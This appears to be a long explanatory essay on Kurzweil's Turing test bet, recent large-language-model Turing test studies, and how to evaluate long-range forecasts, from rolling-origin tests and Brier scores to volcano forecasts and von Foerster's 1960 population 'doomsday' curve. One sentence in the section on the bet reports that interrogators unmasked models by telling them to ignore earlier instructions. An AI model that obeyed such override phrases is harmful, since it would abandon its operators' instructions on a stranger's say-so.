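Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the best-known test of modern systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

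GPT-4.5 did best. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of its games. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s included for comparison, won only 23%, so most interrogators were paying enough attention to spot a poor imitation.

These results depended heavily on the models' instructions. In the successful games, the researchers used a "persona" prompt, which told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they gave the models only some background information and told them to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. GPT-4o received only this basic prompt and won 21% of its games, slightly less than ELIZA.

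Five minutes is very short, so the researchers added a 15-minute version in the journal article, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of its games with the same type of persona prompt, and LLaMa won 56%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants, the only group in the longer test. The nine-point drop could easily be chance, but the result doesn't rule out an effect of extra time.

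A Finnish test lasted longer still. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to struggle with colloquial Finnish, which differs a lot from the written language and is scarce in training data. Instead of writing a persona for the model, they asked it to write its own instructions from a description of the game. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Language was the most misleading clue, although the researchers had expected it to help. Judges who relied on it often took slang as proof of a human writer, and were wrong more often than right.

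That is an impressive result for the machine, but a weak test of whether it is indistinguishable from a person. With so few judges, the 95% range for their accuracy still includes being right about two times in three. The judges also asked only about five questions each, on average. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes only because each participant answered questions as well as asking them.

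### Why these results do not settle the bet

The formal reason is that the committee hasn't called any of these tests. Even if it accepted outside results, the conditions would be too different:

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both candidates at once | 30–100 minutes, about five questions |
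| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university database |
| Human rivals | Three | One | One |
| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges, and rank at least level with two of three humans | Interrogators no better than chance at finding the human | Judges no better than chance at finding the human |

Time is the largest difference. A judge in the bet has 120 minutes for the computer alone, 24 times the length of an entire five-minute game. A longer interview gives the machine more chances to contradict itself and the judge time to try several lines of questioning. The judge's skill may matter just as much. In the five-minute games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its earlier instructions. Few people tried this, but expert judges probably would. Jones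 and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts, to future work.

Kapor's argument for his side has held up less well. In 2002 he wrote that a machine has no body, senses or feelings, and that a smart judge would expose it by asking about "the quintessentially human". He added that most human knowledge is never written down, so no machine could get it from books. But questions about human experiences were among the least effective in the five-minute games, probably because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models have learned from that writing.

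He may still be right if the judge is more persistent. In an earlier test that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model knew the slang and facts of rock climbing but couldn't talk convincingly to climbers about fear or the discipline of training. Two hours would give a judge time to find out what a candidate claims to do and ask about it in detail.

Imitating one particular person is harder still. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on that researcher's friends and colleagues. These judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 games, which isn't significantly different from chance. This matters little for the bet, because its judges don't know the foils. The paper also notes that Turing's figures of five minutes and a 70% detection rate, often taken as his pass mark, were a prediction for about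 the year 2000.

When news spread in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil declined to claim victory in his bet, as Business Insider reported in *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He found the program lacking and published a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

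### What counts as human-level AI

Kurzweil treats the Turing test as a measure of human-level intelligence. In 2002 he argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level". The persona results are a problem for this view, because GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was told to use slang, and that instruction did not make it twice as intelligent.

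Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it about half the time. Even so, Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models won partly by making mistakes as people do. A machine could fail by showing far more knowledge than any human has.

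Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is even harder to define. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

A test wouldn't have settled the argument either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which a system must work out the goals for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast that required 90% would have come true only with the second kind of software.

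If Huang's word is enough, Kurzweil's forecast of AGI has already come true, but Kurzweil's own definition is stricter. According to RIA Novosti's *A Genius Scientist Predicted the Exact Date of the End of Humanity* (2026, title translated), he defines AGI as doing any job and any task better and faster than people do. Neither typed conversation nor a set of puzzles could establish that, since many jobs involve physical work. At a conference in April 2026, Kurzweil conceded that the definition of AGI may be vague but insisted that it would arrive by 2029 at the latest, as Lee reported in the Korean article *An Age Without Death from Ageing Will Come After 2032* (2026, title translated). A firm deadline for a vague event isn't much use as a test, so the Turing test bet is the better guide to whether he was right.

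The odds also depend on how the test is defined. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about the bet itself, and in October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. On the same date, the forecast for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test had a median of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median puts the chance of success before 2030 only a little above one half. The gap is large for two tests with such similar names, although different people answered the two questions.

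### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. The figure has spread widely, including to the title of Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, whose author founded Singularity University with him and calls him a mentor. But Kurzweil graded the predictions himself, and such a percentage depends on how the grader splits the text into predictions, how generously he reads them and how many were already likely to come true when Kurzweil made them.

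Several dated predictions in Kurzweil's argument for the bet are hard to grade. He wrote that before 2020 silicon circuits would match the human brain's processing capacity, which he put at 20 million billion operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2010s, but no desktop computer had reached it by 2020. He didn't specify which kind of computer he meant, so one grader could mark the prediction right and another wrong.

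He also expected that within 20 to 25 years, or by 2027 at the latest, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections. He now expects tiny robots to enter the brain that way in the early 2030s. In 2016 he predicted that from about 2029 medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but by April 2026 he had moved the date to 2032. Grading him on the latest version of each forecast will give him a better score than grading him on the first.

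By contrast, his date for the Turing test has stayed at 2029 since 1999, although his estimate of the computing power required has changed. In his 2024 interview he put it at about a trillion calculations per second, 20,000 times less than his 2002 figure for the brain. He had called the older figure conservatively high and suggested that a machine might need only a thousandth of it, but even that would be 20 times the 2024 figure. It is hard to see how both estimates could give the same year unless other assumptions changed to compensate. Keeping the same date makes the forecast easier to test, but it isn't evidence that the method is precise.

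### If Kurzweil wins

Kurzweil recalls that about a thousand people met at Stanford to discuss his forecast after he made it in 1999, and that they expected it to take a hundred years for a machine to pass the Turing test. A pass before the end of 2029 would strongly favour his date over theirs.

A win for Kurzweil would be weaker evidence for his reasons than for his date. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his forecast depends on having both the hardware and the software "to fully emulate human intelligence". He expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. But the models that now do well in Turing tests learned mostly from human writing, which Kapor thought would never be enough.

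A win for Kurzweil would not be evidence for the fitted pole, which comes from a separate calculation. If historians counted a pass in 2029 as the next great milestone after 1995, it would fit the curve badly, because the interval would be 34 years, about twice the 17 that the curve gives.

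## How to test a fit on data it has not seen

We can test a curve whose pole is in 2029 before that year by comparing its values for earlier years with data that the fit did not use. The comparison is fair only if each forecast uses no information from later dates. This is easy to get wrong with a milestone list, because all the data are already in hand.

### Why the test data must come last

A common way to test a model is to hide a random part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden part. This works for unrelated cases, such as hospital patients, but it works badly for a time series, because most of the hidden values have known values just before and after them. As *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains, the model is then filling in missing values instead of forecasting.

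Filling a gap between known points is much easier than predicting a later one. The gardener's cubic curve predicted 120 centimetres for her sapling's fifth height, which was actually 84. If she instead hides the third height and fits the line and the cubic to the other four, the line gives 53.5 and the cubic gives 56. Both are fairly close to the true height of 50, so the cubic looks almost as good as the line.

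Random splits are even worse for a milestone list, because neighbouring intervals share a date. An analyst who hides the interval from 1900 to 1950 but keeps the intervals on either side has hidden nothing, because the one before ends in 1900 and the one after begins in 1950. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a similar mistake in machine learning, where programmers cut a series into overlapping stretches before they set the test data aside, so future values end up in the training data.

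How much it matters to split data in time order depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random splits with chronological ones, using the same amount of training data for each. The two methods agreed for exchange rates, as we would expect in a market where past prices do little to help predict future ones. But someone who fits an accelerating curve assumes that each value depends on when it occurs, so the split has to be chronological.

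### The rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test goes back to a past date, forecasts the next value from earlier data alone, then moves the date forward and repeats. The "origin" is the date from which each forecast starts. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), forecasters widely regard this kind of test as best practice. The steps are:

1. Fix the data, the formula and the fitting rule, and write them down. For a milestone list, include the rule for what counts as a milestone.
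2. Choose an origin and fit the curve only to data from before that date.
3. Forecast the next value, and give a range with the probability that the value will fall inside it.
4. Wait for the next value. If it is already in the past, reveal it only now.
5. Score the forecast.
6. Add the new value to the data, move the origin forward, and repeat from step 2.
7. Make forecasts with at least one simple baseline from the same data, score them in the same way, and compare.

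A single origin gives only one test, which may fall in an unusual period. Analysts who use several origins can keep all the earlier data at each step or drop the oldest values as they add new ones. Most practitioners keep everything when the series is short, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), and 27 milestones make a very short series.

The baseline matters because some quantities are easy to predict. A forecast of next year's world population may be within 1% of the truth, but assuming the same growth as last year would do about as well.

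### A trial on the last milestones

The Modis–Kurzweil list is long enough for a small trial. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 implies that each interval is about 0.513 times as long as the one before. The simplest baseline is that the next interval will be as long as the last one.

A forecaster in 1775 would know that 314 years had passed since the Renaissance milestone of 1461. On the hyperbola, the next interval should be 0.513 × 314, or 161 years, so the next milestone should come in 1936. On the baseline it should come 314 years later, in 2089. The list has it in 1900. The same calculation for the last three intervals gives:

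| Last known milestone | Interval before it, in years | Forecast from the hyperbola | Forecast from the baseline | Next date on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 314 | 1936 | 2089 | 1900 |
| 1900 | 125 | 1964 | 2025 | 1950 |
| 1950 | 50 | 1976 | 2000 | 1995 |

The hyperbola misses by 36, 14 and 19 years, and the baseline misses by 189, 75 and 5. The hyperbola is closer in two of the three cases, and its average miss is 23 years, compared with 90 for the baseline.

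One problem with this test is that the factor of 0.513 comes from a fit to the whole list, including the three intervals it is supposed to forecast. We can fix this by using, at each origin, only the average factor by which the earlier intervals shrank. That factor is 0.467 in 1775, 0.464 in 1900 and 0.461 in 1950. The forecasts become 1922, 1958 and 1973, with an average miss of 17 years. This is slightly better than before, so including the later intervals in the fit did not help the hyperbola.

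The more serious problem is that Modis chose the milestones with hindsight, which no calculation can correct. A forecaster in 1775 could not have known that historians would treat the steam engines of his day as the latest great turning point.

The town in the invented chronicle had a notable event every year, but the historian's list includes only one per halving. In a rolling-origin test on that list, the forecast "half the previous interval" is exactly right every time and always beats the baseline. Yet someone living in the town would have done best by forecasting another notable event within a year.

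A longer test on the same list has the same weakness. The Modis–Kurzweil list allows 25 forecasts, and the factor of 0.513 beats the baseline in 21 of them. Because someone chose the events afterwards, this shows only that the intervals on the list shrink fairly regularly, which we already knew. It would be overwhelming evidence if the events had been added one by one under a fixed rule. A clean test has to use events after 1995, when the list stops.

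### How to score a forecast

The average error in years is the simplest score, but it gives most weight to the longest intervals. The baseline's 189-year error accounts for about 70% of its total error. Dividing each error by the length of the actual interval treats the three cases more equally. The hyperbola's errors are then 29%, 28% and 43%, and the baseline's are 151%, 150% and 11%.

A forecast with a range also needs a check on its coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about four in five should do so. Past intervals can supply such ranges. At each of the three origins, about four-fifths of the earlier intervals had been between 0.25 and 0.90 times as long as the one before. Applying those factors gives:

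| Last known milestone | 80% range for the next one | Next date on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 1855–2059 | 1900 |
| 1900 | 1932–2013 | 1950 |
| 1950 | 1963–1995 | 1995 |

All three ranges contain the date on the list, though the last only just does. The first range covers more than two centuries, so a miss was unlikely. Three hits are also weak evidence that these are true 80% ranges. Three true 80% ranges would all contain the date about 51% of the time, and three ranges with only a 50% chance each would all do so 12.5% of the time. The result therefore favours true 80% ranges by only about 4 to 1.

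Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, since a forecaster can make every range very wide. Statisticians therefore use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score only if she states the probability she believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

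Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 3% next year. She can state that figure or some other one:

| Probability she states | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance does best by stating 70%, because the score squares the difference between her forecast and the outcome. If the score were the plain difference, she would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would give her a lower, and therefore better, score.

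The same rule can score a forecast of a date. If a forecaster gives a probability for every possible year, these add up to a probability for "by 2030", "by 2035" and so on, and each of those can be given a Brier score once its deadline passes. A forecast of "2029" with no range amounts to 0% for every deadline before 2029 and 100% for 2029 and every later deadline. If the event happens in 2033, that forecast gets the worst possible score for each deadline from 2029 to 2032.

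### Why intermediate values make a better test than the pole

The hyperbola won two of the three comparisons on the last milestones, which luck alone could produce. If each comparison were a coin toss, the hyperbola would win at least two of three half the time. Even five wins out of five would happen by luck once in 32 trials. A pole is a single event, so waiting for it gives at most one test.

A curve fitted to a regularly measured quantity offers many more tests. The hyperbola and the exponential compared at the start have reached 4 and 2.8 by 25 years before the pole, so measurements accurate to 10% would distinguish them by then. An author may reasonably expect the curve to break down close to its pole, but that would not explain a large error 25 years earlier.

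If world output is below a fitted curve in 1990, it will probably be below it in 1991 too, so forty annual figures provide much less evidence than forty independent tests. One way to reduce this problem is to forecast each value from the one just before it, so that an old miss does not count again every year.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did this with gross world product, the total output of the world economy. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know what the distant past implies about growth in this century. Instead of one pole, his model gives a probability for every possible date. In simplified form it is

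growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

Here s and δ are constants. If B is zero, output grows exponentially apart from the shocks, and if B is above zero, the curve can have a pole. The shocks stand for events such as epidemics, which can delay everything that follows.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then ran the model forward from 2019 many times. Output became infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and this median date has a standard error of 8 years. Adding earlier data moved the median to 2041. When he also used annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, it moved to 2060.

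Within the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This certainty comes from the formula, which makes output infinite in almost every run once B is clearly positive and the economy is large. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

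He checked the model in two ways and got different results. In the first check, he fitted it to the whole series and simulated history from 10,000 BCE onwards. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This close match is less impressive than it looks because the fit had already used all of that history.

For the other check, Roodman fitted the model to only the data before each observation, simulated 10,000 paths, and noted where the real figure ranked among them. If the model were right, the ranks would be spread evenly, with no pattern over time. Instead, they were high during the first century of the industrial revolution and have been low since 1960. Output first grew faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and then more slowly.

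This is the rolling-origin test that the other fits lack, and the model does worst in the decades that matter most for its date. The median date for the pole also moved, from 2031 when Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019. With a different set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022. A median is only a halfway point, so passing it would not refute the model, but it is a warning sign that 19 more years of data in the preferred series moved the date 16 years later.

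The model also makes forecasts for years before the pole. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a critique by one of his colleagues, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043, about ten times the recent rate. Ordinary statistics would show growth that fast. The critique also suggests why growth has not risen as the model implies. If new ideas become harder to find, more and more people must look for them to sustain growth, and growth speeds up only if higher output leads to more people. That link has weakened as families have become smaller.

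### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Roodman could run his test in an afternoon because the data already existed, but he also knew how history had gone when he chose the formula. Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids this problem. Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, which developed the bubble formula with a critical time, made such forecasts in the Financial Bubble Experiment.

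Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, wanted to prove when they had made each forecast without revealing it early, since a public warning might lead to speculation. They wrote each forecast in a file and published only the file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from its contents. Any change to the file would change the string, and nobody could work back from the string to the file. Six months later they released the files so that anyone could check them against the fingerprints. They promised to release every forecast, including the failures.

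The first round covered four assets. For each, the group gave a window with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider one with a 90% chance:

| Asset | 60% window | What the group found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October – 29 November 2009 | The rise turned into a plateau around the forecast time |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 – 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one or two months before the forecast |
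| Gold | 5 November 2009 – 25 February 2010 | The price fell 13% in 68 days, starting inside the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 – 16 March 2010 | The price fell 12% inside the window, then recovered |

The group counted Brazilian shares and gold as successes, the bonds as having changed too early, and cotton as unclear. They had not defined success in advance, though they admitted that they would have liked to. They counted Brazilian shares as a success because growth had stopped earlier, although the largest fall, 11%, came about two weeks after even the 90% window had closed. They also had no baseline. Cotton had similar falls in the previous year, so a window chosen at random might also have contained one.

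The group named seven more bubbles in May 2010 and gave windows for four of them (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010). In the third round, reported in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25. They later scored each forecast as −1, 0 or 1, and called the scoring "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 timing forecasts got the top score, and at least three got the lowest.

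The 25 forecasts are much closer to one test than to 25, although their results sound far more convincing than two out of four. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data the group used. World markets moved together, so a single turn could produce many of the successes.

The group chose moderate bubbles because great crashes happen only once or twice a decade. They explained that collecting enough great crashes for a reliable conclusion would take longer than an academic career. A singularity date fitted to a list of milestones is far harder to test, because there is only one human history.

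### Volcano forecasts in hindsight and in real time

Volcanologists have more events to work with, and some of them use the same curve as Korotayev. Small earthquakes often become more frequent before an eruption. The failure forecast method assumes that their rate follows

rate = k / (failure time − time)^p

where k is a constant and p is usually close to 1. With p equal to 1, one divided by the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the failure time. If a volcano has 10 earthquakes a day on Monday and 20 a day five days later, the inverse rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. It will reach zero after another five days, which is the forecast date of the eruption.

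For milestones, the inverse rate is the interval between one milestone and the next. The interval after 1775 was 125 years and the one after 1900 was 50, and a straight line through those points reaches zero in 1983. The intervals after 1900 and 1950 were 50 and 45 years, and a line through them reaches zero in 2400. Fitting more points makes the estimated date less sensitive to any one interval.

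*Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (Bell, Naylor and colleagues, 2011) used artificial data to show that a straight-line fit is also biased. Least squares works best when errors above and below the line are equally likely and equally large, but inverting a rate distorts them. If the true rate is 10 earthquakes a day, its inverse is 0.1. A day with 5 earthquakes gives an inverse of 0.2, which is 0.1 too high, while a day with 15 gives 0.067, which is only 0.033 too low. In 200 artificial sequences that all failed on day 1,000, the forecasts in the last third of the period were always too early.

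Bell and colleagues got much better results by fitting the rates directly with a method that allows for the way random counts vary. On artificial sequences, its average error was close to zero. On real earthquakes before the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, both methods forecast the eruption too early, though the new one came closer. The old method often gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made. In a later study, *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013), forecast errors were again larger than in the artificial examples, especially close to the eruption. A method that works on data generated from the assumed curve may therefore still fail on a real volcano.

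Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations*, tested the method on 64 sequences of earthquakes that preceded eruptions at volcanoes in Mexico, Indonesia and Réunion. The method successfully forecast half of the eruptions in hindsight, using the complete sequences, but 36% when it used only the data available at each moment, as a forecaster would have to.

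They also set two criteria for judging in real time whether a forecast was reliable. Of the forecasts that met them, 83% succeeded. A method that usually fails can therefore still be useful if there is a way to tell which of its forecasts to trust. But all 64 sequences ended in eruptions, so these percentages do not account for false alarms, in which earthquakes become more frequent but no eruption follows.

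Accurate forecasts also come late in the build-up. For explosions of the Mexican volcano Colima that followed a single phase of acceleration, *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* obtained accurate dates about 80% of the way through. Someone forecasting a pole decades away has no data from the steep final stretch.

*Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a current experiment that combines the volcano method with sealed forecasts. The experiment aims to forecast the next eruption of an underwater volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon, whose last three eruptions were in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Two members of the team used the swelling of the sea floor to forecast the 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, to within a one-year window. The same technique later failed to give reliable forecasts because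 the swelling did not continue at a steady rate, so one success was not enough to validate it.

The new model adds oscillations to the accelerating curve, as in the bubble formula. The team had previously applied it only in hindsight, to 109 landslides, eruptions and other events. Between November 2025 and November 2026 they sealed twelve forecasts, which they will open after the next eruption, or at some later date if the forecasts prove wrong. The test shares a weakness with the bubble experiment, because the team plans to set the statistical criteria for success only after opening the files.

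## The population curve that pointed to November 2026

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to world population. The curve has a pole, a point where it goes to infinity, at 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the forecast can be checked against 66 years of population data collected since it was made.

### A growth law for a species that cooperates

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest model of a population, in which births minus deaths per head stay constant and numbers grow exponentially. Biologists usually let growth slow as numbers rise, because more animals compete for the same food. The three authors thought humans might do the opposite. People can communicate and form "coalitions", until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could then find better ways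 to live and grow faster per head:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. If k is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. Solving the equation gives a curve with a pole:

N = K / (pole − time)^k

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. Their series ran to 1958, although they left that year's figure out of the fit. Least squares gave

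N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − time)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The curve's exponent is so close to 1 that it is almost the same hyperbola Korotayev later fitted to milestones.

Von Foerster and his co-authors gave the pole a margin of ±5.5 years, which covers about 4,000 days, so the choice of a single day was a joke. According to *Science*'s news report, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday.

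The paper includes an early version of a rolling-origin test. It claims that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that its own prediction is accurate to within about 10. If we take the years 800, 1600 and 1810 for the three rulers, those errors are 24%, 26% and 14% of the time that was left, and the paper's own is 15%. But the calculations were not published. Nobody in Charlemagne's day had an estimate of world population, so his forecast would also have depended on figures that scholars reconstructed much later.

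They also argued that their forecast was fairly safe because it extended only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true when measured in years, but the curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the final 4%.

### How seriously the authors meant it

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" the population will become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. The paper is also clearly playful in places. Von Foerster and his colleagues ran the formula backwards to find the date of a lone "Adam" and got 200 billion years ago, far more than the age of the universe.

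The authors argued seriously for birth control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. They wrote that food would not be the problem, because technology had kept up for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. They predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

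Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never publicly explained the joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that the joke had confused even him. *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, and he wrote a withering reply before learning that the letter was also a joke. The files also contain his answer to a woman in Nova Scotia who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies. He agreed with her wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had.

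In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster. Rocha thinks its larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. That is hard to reconcile with the paper itself, in which von Foerster and his coauthors claimed they could predict doomsday to within ten years.

According to the paper's subtitle, the population will become infinite only if it "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". This condition alone would make the date almost impossible to refute, because any slowdown in growth would break it. But the formula also gives a population and a growth rate for every year before 2026, and we can check those.

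### What happened to the population

RPI's *Human Population* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives the years in which the population reached each billion from three to seven. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives the World Bank's figure for 2023, and Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) gives the estimate for 2026. The last column is a simple baseline that starts from 3 billion in 1960 and grows at a constant 1.48% a year, the rate the 1960 curve gives for that year.

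| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 curve | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1976 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1988 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 47 | 7.6 |
| 2026 (middle of the year) | 8.3 | 480 | 8.0 |

For about thirty years the forecast held up well, with the population if anything ahead of it. The population then fell behind the curve in the early or mid-1990s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates this to about 1993, whereas Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994. The difference is unimportant because the curve and the population were then so close that revising an estimate by 1% or 2% moves the crossing by about a year.

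After that the forecast failed completely. Its margin of error, which runs until 2032, is too small to account for the failure. Moving the pole to the end of that range and keeping the rest of the formula the same still gives 31 billion people for the middle of 2026.

The baseline also makes the curve's early success less impressive. The curve was about 8% too low in 1976 and 4% too low in 1988, while the baseline was about 5% and 9% too low. A forecaster who assumed that the growth rate would never rise would have done about as well as one who used the curve. By 2026, the baseline is only 4% too low, partly by luck, because the population first grew faster than 1.48% a year and later more slowly, so the errors largely cancelled out.

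### Why the growth rate gave earlier warning

The curve also predicts how fast the population should be growing. Von Foerster and his co-authors printed the formula in their paper:

growth rate = 0.99 / (2026.87 − time)

This gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.4% in 1985 and 2.7% in 1990. The rate has to keep rising, but the real population explosion peaked in the early 1960s and then began to fade, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). The dates in the first table are enough to calculate average growth for each period:

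| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth the curve requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1976 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1976–1988 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 1988–1999 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2011 | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 2011–2023 | 1.2% | 11.6% |

For the twelve years to 1988, the population grew more slowly than the curve predicted, but at the end of that period it was still almost 5% larger than the predicted total. Rounding in the dates does not explain the slow growth, because average growth would still be only 2.0% a year if the fifth billion had taken 11 years instead of 12.

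The growth rate was evidence against the forecast about ten years before the population level was, because the level includes all the growth of earlier years. In 1976 the population was about 9% above the curve. That gap roughly halved over the next twelve years and closed by about 1993. Because the original estimates were typically 7% off the curve, the level still gave no reason to doubt the forecast until about 1998.

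An alert reader might have noticed even sooner that the population was growing more slowly than the curve required. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, Keyfitz (1977) wrote in September 1976 that the population was just passing 4 billion and would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at its present rate of increase. This implies growth of 1.8% a year, compared with the curve's 2.0%.

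The small gap in 1976 would not have settled anything on its own, because a growth rate is calculated from two population estimates and errors in either one affect it. If estimates ten years apart are each off by 1% in opposite directions, the rate can be wrong by 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the 1976 gap. Modern figures are good enough to test both the population level and the growth rate, but estimates for the Middle Ages are far worse and centuries apart, so only the level is worth testing for that period.

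The slowdown also showed what was wrong with the growth law. Origo attributes the population explosion to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies, which kept more children alive, rather than to a wish for larger families. Once most children survived, parents had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The 1960 equation combines births and deaths in a single rate that rises with the number of people. It can describe the fall in deaths, but not parents responding to that fall by having fewer children.

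### The argument in *Science*

The paper annoyed many specialists. On 24 March 1961, *Science* printed eleven pages of letters, including the authors' reply, which a library catalogue lists as Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), *Doomsday*. Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily, but the authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions.

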